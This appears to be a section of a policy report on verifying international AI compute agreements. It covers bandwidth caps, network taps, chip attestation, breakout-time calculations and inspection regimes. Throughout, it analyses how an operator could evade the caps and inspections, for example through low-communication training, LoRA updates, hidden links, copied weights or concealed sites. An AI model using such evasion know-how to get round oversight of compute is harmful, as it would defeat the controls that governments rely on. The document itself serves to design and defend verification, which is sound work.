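Both the timing and memory checks need a clock that the operator cannot alter. If the operator supplies the start and finish times, it can overstate how long the declared job took to hide time spent on an undeclared one.

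## Network limits and reporting by the chips themselves

A verifier could rely less on the operator's clocks and records by changing the equipment. It could restrict the links between groups of chips so that the groups cannot train a large model together, or require chips that measure their own work and sign the results.

### Capping the links between groups

Large training runs exchange gradients at every step, while inference mostly passes text in and out of the group of chips that holds the model. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference by placing chips in groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group and only about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) between a group and everything else. Inspectors would check the cables and switches, and cameras would monitor them between visits. They would not need to see the operator's code, data or weights.

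Take the 200-billion-weight model from the earlier example, training on 10,000 chips in 78 groups. At every six-second step, each group has to send a 400-gigabyte gradient and receive the average. That is 3.2 × 10¹² bits in each direction. If each of the 128 chips has its own link of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), sending takes about 0.06 seconds. Through the cap, it takes

3.2 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds,

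or 37 days. Each step would last more than 500,000 times as long, and in 90 days the cluster would complete two steps instead of 1.3 million.

Text needs far less capacity. An operator can send each token as a 17-bit number, which is enough to label about 131,000 tokens. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 H100s running a large model could process about 40,000 input tokens a second, or roughly 0.7 Mb/s. That is under the cap, but they extrapolated from a test on 16 chips, and a larger group might work faster.

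Loading the model under the cap would also take 37 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that occasionally restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could exchange gradients while the link was at full speed, but each group would by then have trained alone for 28,800 steps. The experiments they cite went up to 500 steps between exchanges, and in one of them a model with 1.1 billion weights did worse at 500 steps than at 125. A link that opened only for incoming data would let the operator load a model without letting the groups exchange updates.

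### Training methods that need less communication

Researchers have been reducing how much data computers must exchange during training. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-weight model over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 groups, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained separately for 30 steps at a time. Each group then shared only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to its weights, rounded to two bits each. The group kept a record of what it had left out and added that to later updates.

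Lidin and colleagues report that each 20 minutes of computing was followed by a 70-second exchange, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. They assumed connections of at most 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. The 70 seconds is hard to explain, because the compression settings imply an update of about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload at 110 Mb/s. The finished model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, on several tests and somewhat worse on others.

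The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.5% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralized run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

Google has tested another method, in which each group sends a different twenty-fourth of its weights at every step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 Gb/s to 0.84 Gb/s in simulations of a 5-billion-weight model spread over eight data centers. Models with up to 9 billion weights performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026).

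The table applies these settings to the 200-billion-weight model. The last row is Scher and Thiergart's guess at what a determined cheat might achieve, with updates 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent.

| Method | Each group sends | Average rate | Slowdown at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient at every step | 400 GB every 6 seconds | 533 Gb/s | 530,000 times |
| Google's settings, 4 bits per weight | 100 GB every 144 seconds | 5.6 Gb/s | 5,600 times |
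| Covenant-72B's settings | 5.5 GB every 3 minutes | 240 Mb/s | 240 times |
| Scher and Thiergart's assumption | 4 GB every 10 minutes | 53 Mb/s | 53 times |

Even in the last row, a 90-day run would take 13 years. The 1 Mb/s cap therefore still works in theory, but it has lost most of its original margin. A cap of 1 Gb/s, the speed of an ordinary office cable, would stop conventional training but not Covenant-72B's method. Nobody has shown that these settings work with 78 groups and a model this large, and in Google's tests quality fell slightly with 16 groups.

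An operator could also split the model's layers between groups, so that each group passes on its intermediate results instead of gradients. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each token requires sending 5,000 16-bit numbers, so the cap allows 12.5 tokens a second, while the training run processes 3.3 million a second. Compressing the numbers a hundredfold would still leave the run more than 2,000 times too slow.

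Google's method poses a different problem for data centers without caps, because groups of chips can join and leave during training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated spare chips becoming available for part of each day. Temporarily quadrupling the number of groups cut training time by 38% with little change in quality. An operator could borrow inference chips for training at night in the same way.

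### Large inference groups and reinforcement learning

A cap does not restrict what a group does internally. At the speeds assumed earlier, 128 chips could do about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as the whole Covenant-72B run. Larger groups could do proportionally more, and operators have good reasons to want them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it generated answers on groups of 144 chips.

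Some operators also process prompts on one set of chips and generate answers on another. The record of each conversation has to move between the two sets and can take up hundreds of kilobytes per token, so both sets would have to be in the same capped group. Images and video would quickly fill a 1 Mb/s link. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting most groups to text and monitoring the others more closely.

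Reinforcement learning is harder to stop. The groups that generate rollouts send back only text, which fits under the cap. Sending them a full set of updated weights would take too long. But if the operator used LoRA and the added weights were 0.1% of the model, the update would be 400 megabytes and take under an hour to send. One group could then do all the training while the rest generated rollouts. It is unclear how much an operator could improve a frontier model this way. The cap would not slow the production of synthetic data.

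Inspectors also have to be sure that a group has no other connection. A hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone could carry about 500 Mb/s, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. In 2024, they thought a working system would take less than two years to develop.

### Taps that copy the traffic

With a cap alone, the verifier does not learn what passes through the link. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that copy the data moving between chips. Both sides would examine the taps before use, and the verifier would compare the copies with the declared work.

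Depending on where it sits, a tap could record the programs sent to the chips, the weights as they load, users' prompts and answers, and the gradients. These include a developer's most valuable secrets and its customers' private data, so the operator would need to be sure that the tap could not send them out of the building.

Storing everything would be impractical, because the 78 groups in the example would send about 40 exabytes (40 billion gigabytes) of gradients in 90 days. A tap could instead store hashes while the operator kept the records, so that the verifier could later check selected stretches by recomputing them.

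A simpler tap could count bytes without reading their content. It would easily detect 400 gigabytes leaving a group every six seconds. It might not identify 5.5 gigabytes every three minutes as training, especially since the groups in the Covenant-72B run exchanged updates through commercial cloud storage instead of directly. Encryption would also limit a tap to measuring the amount and timing of the traffic unless the operator shared its keys.

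Baker and colleagues list two unsolved problems: building suitable taps or finding existing ones, and working out how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only what its operator declared.

### Chips that sign their own reports

Attestation lets a chip prove which software it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the chip starts, built-in code computes a hash of the software being loaded. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs both the number and the hash with its key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the approved software. Because the random number is new each time, the operator cannot replay an old answer.

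This identifies the software that controls the chip, but the verifier also needs to know which jobs the chip ran. The approved software would have to log them reliably, even if the operator wrote programs to hide what they were doing. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem.

Attestation can also help locate a chip. If a server gets a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away, because the signal cannot have traveled there and back faster than light. An operator can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. But anyone who extracts the chip's key can have another machine answer from somewhere else.

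A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Nvidia sells a version for its AI chips called Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two governments could agree on a test program and run it on a model in an enclave without either seeing the other's secrets. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-funded state.

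Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would move these functions to a separate secure processor beside each AI chip. James Petrie and colleagues developed the idea in 2024 and 2025. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. It would sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and that operators could add it to existing chips.

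| Mechanism | What both sides must trust | What exists | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth cap | That a group has no hidden connection | Cables, switches and cameras | A switch whose setting inspectors can check, but no new chips |
| Network tap | That the tap misses nothing and leaks nothing | Possibly some suitable taps | Taps for fast chip links, and redesigned hardware around the chip for the strongest versions |
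| Attestation and enclaves | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and the secrecy of its key | Secure startup and Confidential Computing on some chips | New chips with openly vetted, tamper-resistant security features |
| FlexHEG | The added processor and its enclosure | Published designs | The processor and enclosure, which operators might add to existing chips |

### China's objections to chip controls

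Attestation is especially awkward between rivals because one of them may have designed the chip. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export rules. It asked Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks and provide supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and said US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control.

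The regulator's statement gave no technical evidence of a backdoor, but the concern is reasonable because a buyer cannot easily rule out a hidden function among billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning sample chips and comparing their layout with the published design, though researchers have not yet made this work.

China objected to features that only the United States would control, but an agreement could give both countries the same powers. Under Plan A, a proposal that Astral Codex Ten defends, chips would eventually have software that let either China or the United States stop the chips at any time. This would be fairer than one-sided control, but it would let either government shut down the other's data centers in a crisis. Baker and colleagues recommend instead requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

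Caps and taps avoid part of this dispute because neither requires a shutdown feature in the chip. The equipment is also much simpler than an AI chip, and each side can take it apart before installation.

### Changing a pipe and changing a program

Changes to the pipes at an enrichment plant stay visible, as they did at Fordow. Designers can make such changes easier to notice, for example by welding the pipework, as the 2015 Iran nuclear deal required.

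A bandwidth cap puts a similar physical limit on an AI cluster. To train across groups, an operator would have to open a switch or lay a cable, though that would be much quicker than repiping a cascade. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could easily abandon the arrangement, as the United States abandoned the Iran deal. Governments might also have to lower the cap as training methods improve.

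Without a limit on the network, an operator can turn an inference cluster into a training cluster by loading a different program. The cabling stays the same, so an inspector walking through the building would not notice the change. A signed report from the chip could reveal the new program, but only if the inspector could trust the chip.

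## Calculating breakout time for a civilian AI cluster

Suppose a state has declared a cluster for inference, and the chips have been answering customers' questions. It then loads a training program and starts building a model that an agreement forbids. Breakout time runs from that decision to the finished model, and the calculation resembles the one for centrifuges:

breakout time = required FLOP / (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization) + time to change the software and network.

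### From inference to a finished model

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is five times the level at which the US order of 2023 required developers to report a run. It is also more than seven times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives as 6.6 × 10²⁵. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would need

5 × 10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁷ seconds,

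or 146 days. A million H100s would need about 15 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips, so a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had an estimated equivalent of 1.74 million H100s and used roughly half of them for inference. That half could finish the run in about 17 days if the sites involved could train together efficiently. Customers would notice if the whole fleet stopped serving them, so a state that wanted to stay hidden would have to use a smaller share.

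The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146 days | 15 days |
| 20% utilization | 292 days | 29 days |
| 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed | 73 days | 7 days |
| 30 days to rewire the network | 176 days | 45 days |
| A saved model supplies 80% of the computation | 29 days | 3 days |
| Better algorithms cut the computation by two-thirds | 49 days | 5 days |

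Apart from the rewiring row, these figures assume that changing the software and network takes no time. That is pessimistic but reasonable if the operator has tested its training program on a small lawful cluster and the network is already fast enough. The IAEA's conversion times are based on a similar assumption. The 30 days for rewiring is only a guess. A delay that long would increase breakout time by a fifth at the smaller cluster but triple it at the larger one, so limits on the network add proportionally more time at the biggest sites.

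### Saved weights as a stock

Saved weights can give a head start, much as a stock of enriched uranium does. If an operator stopped a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run after 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and kept the weights, it could resume later with a fifth of the computation left. A finished model from a different project is a less certain head start, because its design or training data may not suit the new purpose.

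A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, treats existing models as a kind of stock. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for those above 10²² FLOP, and ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models will have public weights that nobody can recall, but an agreement can limit further training on them. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²³ limit in about 42 minutes.

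Reinforcement learning could shorten breakout further if it needed much less computation than the original training. If adding a forbidden capability to a saved model required 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the run would take 15 days on 100,000 chips at 40% utilization. But if rollouts account for 70% of the time and a quarter of the arithmetic, and utilization is 40% during the weight updates, average utilization is only 16%. The run would then take about 37 days on 100,000 chips, or about four days on a million.

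Starting from a saved model does not always shorten training much. Cursor says that 85% of the computation for one of its models came after it downloaded Kimi K2.5. If the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run had the same split, 100,000 chips would still need 124 days instead of 146.

### How better algorithms shorten the time

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. That rate is uncertain, so the table also shows factors of six and ten. The table applies to 100,000 H100s starting from nothing.

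| Years of progress | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 days | 146 days | 146 days |
| 1 | 49 days | 24 days | 15 days |
| 2 | 16 days | 4 days | 1.5 days |
| 3 | 5 days | 16 hours | 3.5 hours |

Progress may also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation required by a factor of 7.2. An improvement of that size would cut 146 days to 20. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would have plenty of warning that an agreement was becoming unstable if progress were steady, but might have very little if it were sudden. They would therefore restrict algorithm research as well as chip use.

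An operator benefits only from algorithmic improvements it knows about, and past rates of algorithmic progress may not continue, especially under a research ban. But a state that learned of an improvement before its rivals could break out faster than they expected. Centrifuges also improve, but inspectors can see new ones when an operator installs them, whereas a better training algorithm changes only the software.

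### Why there is no significant quantity of computation

Computation has no fixed equivalent of the 8 kg figure for plutonium, partly because algorithms improve and partly because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model.

Proposed limits reflect this uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them limit training, one to 10²⁴ FLOP, one to 10²⁵ and two to 10²⁷. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the lowest limit in seven hours, the middle one in three days and the highest in 292 days.

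Even the lowest limit can give useful warning. If a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a state that passes 10²⁴ still has nearly all of the work ahead of it, so inspectors could treat the breach as an early sign. The state could train the same model without reaching a limit of 10²⁷. The Iran nuclear deal similarly set its enrichment limit, 3.67%, far below weapons grade. Breakout time should therefore run until the state has trained a dangerous model, even though nobody can say exactly how much compute that takes.

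A fixed limit would also become less effective over time. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²⁴ within six years. If it fell sixfold each year, that would happen in about three and a half years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that more actors could then break the agreement and that inspectors would have to find smaller sites.

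### What the proposed limits would allow

Some proposals also limit how fast a cluster can calculate. Dividing the limit on total computation by the limit on speed gives the shortest time in which one cluster could reach the computation limit. The table shows this time for the MIRI draft and for two proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

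| Proposal | Total FLOP | FLOP per second | Time at full speed | Time at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, approval required | 10²² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) | 7 days | 18 days |
| Scher and colleagues, ban | 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) | 2 years | 5 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 116 days | 290 days |

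Scher and colleagues also arrive at about seven days and two years. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and run at 50% utilization, which cancels that gain.

These times are for one cluster working alone. Clusters that trained together would need less time, and MIRI has since changed its draft to make joint training harder. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, to the limit on computing speed. Any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model across many small sites and require five times as many sites.

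The 16-chip limit does nothing to slow a breakout at a monitored facility. Under the MIRI draft, large data centers could keep running existing models, and any of them with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. Scher and colleagues discuss this objection and write that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using today's AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. With breakout times this short, whether they are right depends heavily on how quickly governments would act.

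The draft would give states 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities. In that time, 100,000 H100s that inspectors had not yet reached could do about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or four-fifths of the run in the example.

### How weights differ from uranium

The two breakout formulas have the same form, but what happens before and after production is different.

| | Enriched uranium | Trained model |
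|---|---|---|
| Stock | Uranium at 60% needs about 2% of the original work | Saved weights may leave most of the work or very little |
| Changing over the plant | The operator has to repipe cascades | The operator loads a program and may have to rewire the network |
| After production | Building a weapon takes months or longer | The model can run on the same chips almost at once |
| Detection | Days for altered pipes, often weeks for swipe samples | Seconds to a day in small tests and simulations |
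| Reversal | Inspectors can remove or dilute the uranium | The operator can delete the weights but cannot prove that no copy remains |
| Copying | Impossible | Cheap and fast |

The most important difference is that a state can copy saved weights and leave the originals in place, so inspectors find nothing missing. Diverting uranium, by contrast, makes the declared stock smaller than the recorded amount.

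This makes hidden sites more dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site with 10,000 would need four years to do the run in the example from scratch, but less than ten months if it started with a copied model that supplied 80% of the computation. Starting with uranium enriched to 60% shortens a secret effort far more, from over six years to 27 days in the earlier example, but the state first has to get the uranium out of a plant that inspectors are watching. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a closely monitored data center. If the state operates the data center, that security would have to stop the people who run it from taking the weights out.

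Stopping a breakout partway also achieves less with AI than with uranium. Inspectors who reach a centrifuge plant in time can secure the partly enriched uranium, but an AI operator that keeps its saved weights can resume training later, so three interrupted runs of 49 days could achieve as much as one of 146. The objection that a single bomb is of little use to a state doesn't apply to AI, because one finished model can run on as many chips as the state has.

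### When a response could come in time

As with uranium, detection and response together have to take less time than breakout. Suppose monitors raise an alarm within a day and inspectors need two weeks to confirm it. Governments would then have more than four months to respond if the operator is training on 100,000 H100s, but almost no time if it is using a million, because the run would finish at about the same time as the inspection.

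Even travel time matters at that scale. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. In that time, a million H100s could do 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4's training. The draft would also give inspectors continuing access to the chips, at least at first, which they would need at the largest sites.

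With only days available, governments would have to agree on the response beforehand. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort and note that someone could cut the power to a whole facility from one point. But they don't say who would decide or what would happen if the state refused. Plan A, the proposal to give the United States and China the power to stop each other's chips, provides for a refusal. According to the commentary *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, large data centers would be placed or built so that their computing power could be disabled or destroyed if the deal collapsed. That could shorten the response to hours, but it would make a false alarm much more dangerous and would not recover weights the operator had already copied elsewhere.

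A state could also leave an agreement openly. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends fixed-term limits that states could withdraw from in extraordinary circumstances. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. The same notice period for AI would be six times as long as the 15-day run, but it would help only if the departing state kept to the limits until the period ended.

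Rivals could respond to a violation by resuming their own development instead of trying to stop the violator. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up. After two years of pause, it needs only 5.7 months, because both countries have kept adding chips. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at first, but too slow a year later. Gan's inputs are illustrative and come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A. The times are longer than those for a single cluster partly because the follower has to make research progress as well as train models.

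A follower that overtakes the leader may not stay ahead. In Gan's model, even a leader that pauses for the full three years while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced level first, less than four months after restarting. A late response is therefore disastrous only if the follower can do something irreversible during its temporary lead.

If a saved model can supply most of the computation, some breakouts would be too fast for any response that began with an alarm. A million H100s would need three days if the saved model supplied 80% of the computation, and one day if efficiency then tripled over a year. Governments could lengthen those times only in advance, by limiting chips, the links between them or the models that states may keep. To give the one-year warning that negotiators sought from Iran, a state without a saved model could have no more than about 40,000 H100s, or 2%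 of OpenAI's estimated fleet. A state with the saved model could have no more than 8,000.

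## What an inspection regime for AI workloads would require

None of these methods alone could show that a country's data centers had done only permitted work. Power readings can suggest that chips are training a model but cannot show its size. Recomputation can confirm only the jobs that were declared. Inspectors would have to combine several methods, and they would also need a rule to enforce, a list of the chips and a procedure for handling alarms.

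### A rule that inspectors can check

An agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, would also need simpler rules whose violation inspectors can detect, because they cannot measure a run's total FLOP directly. Operators might have to keep large groups of chips at declared sites, file a hash of each job's records when the job ends, and not tamper with the monitoring equipment. An undeclared job would then violate the agreement whatever its size.

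An inspection regime must also attach consequences to refusing an inspection. Otherwise, the easiest way to hide a forbidden run would be to keep inspectors out. Baker and colleagues note that governments can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation. An agreement could also make the refusal itself a breach.

An inspection regime for data centers would not cover AI in mobile devices such as weapons. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects detailed rules on such AI to face severe political obstacles.

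### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, reviewed the literature, and proposed six largely independent layers of verification. Each could verify compliance by itself if governments fully built it, so having several would provide backup.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs that chips keep of their own work | A rival may have supplied the chips | Some features are common, but operators could probably get around them |
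| Network taps | Copies of the data moving between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs substantial research |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar readings, checked against recomputed jobs | Needs new sensors and trusted clusters | Needs substantial research |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty | Could start with little preparation |
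| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Accomplices may lie well | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | States already do this |

The layers that could start soonest are also the ones whose effectiveness is hardest to estimate. Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden run has a 1% chance of reporting it. With 300 people involved, there is a 95% chance that at least one will, but with 20 people the chance is only 18%. The 95% figure holds only if people decide independently, and a government that threatened their families could silence most of them at once.

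The technical layers could also fail together. If three layers each missed 30% of violations and their failures were unrelated, only 2.7% of violations would escape all three. But a state that expelled the inspectors would disable the taps, sensors and interviews on the same day, leaving national intelligence as the main layer. Iran's restrictions similarly removed several of the IAEA's methods together.

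### Making an inventory of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips outside those sites. They consider the second task feasible because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging to a declared data center. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, governments could halt its production.

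Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. The sites it identified held only 15% of the total.

Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with sales records and a right of entry should do much better. They would need to, because if 1% of the 20.2 million chips were missing from the list and each was as fast as an H100, those chips could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the breakout example in about 72 days. If 0.1% were missing, the optimistic end of the range estimated for Plan A, the same run would take about two years.

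The inventory of AI chips would begin with each country's declaration. Inspectors could visit sites, compare serial numbers with the manufacturers' records and ask where any missing chips had gone. Honest companies would also have missing chips, because chips break and owners resell them, so the agreement would have to specify what proof of destruction or sale inspectors would accept.

Astral Codex Ten reports that some critics called Plan A's chip registry a "global panopticon", and defends the registry as a way for the United States and China to know where all the chips are. A list of chips and addresses doesn't show what anyone asks a chatbot, so the objection to the registry is weak, but it is stronger against the taps and records that inspectors would use inside data centers.

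### Searching for undeclared data centers

Large data centers are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A state could therefore spread 100,000 H100s across a dozen buildings below that size, if it could accept slower links between them.

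Smaller sites also leave fewer other clues because they employ fewer people, need fewer permits and look more like ordinary warehouses, so inspectors would have many more buildings to consider. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden sites will fail before the other two tasks do. Two of the eight proposals they compared include no method of finding hidden sites.

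If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to find hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. Factory records would therefore be more valuable than another satellite, and a state planning to cheat would do best to hide chips before signing.

### From an alarm to a finding

One model for handling an alarm is the IAEA's inquiry into the uranium particles enriched to 83.7% that it found at Fordow. The agency first asked Iran for an explanation, then turned to further samples and operating data.

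Suppose a declared inference site has a hall of 20,000 H100s, and the hall's power meter registers a steady two-second cycle, a possible sign of training. The inspectors first check the meter's seal and calibration, then look at a second instrument that counts the data passing between groups of chips. That count is also high, which makes a faulty meter or an unusual inference job less likely.

The inspectors then ask the operator to explain within a day. The operator replies that it was running a large batch of offline inference and moving conversation records between chips. This is plausible, since both can happen in lawful work. The operator had already filed hashes of Monday's job records, so it cannot rewrite them to fit its explanation.

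Next, the inspectors choose 60 of those records at random, as in the earlier sampling example, and have a trusted cluster repeat the work. All 60 results match the records.

Even if the declared jobs are genuine, they may not account for everything the chips did. The hall had 480,000 chip-hours available on Monday, and the declared jobs account for 470,000 of them. At 40% utilization, the other 10,000 could have supplied about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.4% of the banned amount. One such day isn't alarming, but a run that used the same gap every day would reach the banned amount in about 70 days. The inspectors therefore look for the cause of the gap and keep a running total, as the IAEA follows the trend in material unaccounted for.

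If the gap was idle time and the meter's readings support that, the inspectors can close the case. If they cannot explain the gap, they should report that the evidence neither contradicts nor confirms the operator's account. If the operator produces a false record or refuses to produce one at all, they would refer the matter to the governments as a breach.

The inquiry has to move much faster than the one at Fordow, where 67 days passed between when the agency took swipe samples and when it said it had no further questions. In 67 days, 20,000 H100s could do about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 46 times the limit. The agreement would need a way to stop the suspected work while inspectors investigated.

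*Article VII* of the MIRI draft treaty (If Anyone Builds It) says that when inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a group of chips, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must continually confirm that they stay off. A milder measure would disconnect the fast links between groups but let each group keep serving customers. Either measure would penalize an honest operator after a false alarm, so the agreement might limit it to a few days unless inspectors found further cause for concern.

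Somebody also has to decide what counts as enough evidence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see all computing but gives them no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because if the United States and China could each veto findings, neither would have to accept one against itself.

### Inference first, or training as well?

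Supporters of verification disagree about what to build first. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario setting out Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, countries first declare their computing infrastructure and then halt all new training, probably under inference-only verification. Training resumes after long negotiations.

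A complete halt to AI training would be much easier to inspect than a ceiling on training compute. Under a ceiling, inspectors have to add up the compute used by many jobs. If all training is forbidden, any new set of weights is a violation, whatever its size. Inspectors could keep a list of approved models and check that the chips ran only those, without having to judge whether an experiment was innocent.

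The first controls could also be simple. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections that carry about 100 megabytes a second. Exchanging the 400-gigabyte gradient from the earlier example would then take more than an hour instead of about a second. Under another suggested limit, 100 kilobytes a second, the exchange would take 46 days. Training methods that need less communication would reduce these delays.

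A more durable regime would change the chips themselves. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year pause during which manufacturers would limit production to inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the chips could also be set to run only approved models. These limits would apply only to new hardware, so governments would still have to monitor or dismantle the millions of training-capable chips already in use.

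Others do not want verification to depend on a halt. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo Design, a hardware firm that builds verification tools, calls for "radical optionality" rather than a single plan. It lists claims that inspectors might check, including that hardware is used only for inference and that a training run is following agreed code and data.

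That second option is worth keeping open. Governments might reject a halt but accept safety tests before release, and inspectors would then have to know which model they were testing and how it was made. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, suggests an "if-then" policy. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources toward inference and new applications, or toward research that makes further automation safer. An inspectorate that could recognize only inference would struggle to check that safety research.

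Inference-only rules also have a loophole, since synthetic data and rollouts come from inference. An inspected site could do much of the work for a model being trained elsewhere. Companies might press for a wider definition of inference that lets models keep learning from their users.

Reliable training checks do not exist yet, partly because verifiers lack a general defense against forged transcripts. In the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant recommended starting with inference and auditing finished models until training verification was ready. That order is sensible, but audits are a limited substitute for training verification because they cover only the models that the operator presents.

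How long the halt should last also affects the choice. Scher and colleagues consider a halt the only acceptable protection against losing control of AI. Plan A's case against a permanent halt, as Hardlyworking1 reports it, is that the halt would probably collapse within years or decades, and that the chance of a successful secret project would grow in the meantime. But Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, say Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody had learned how to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions.

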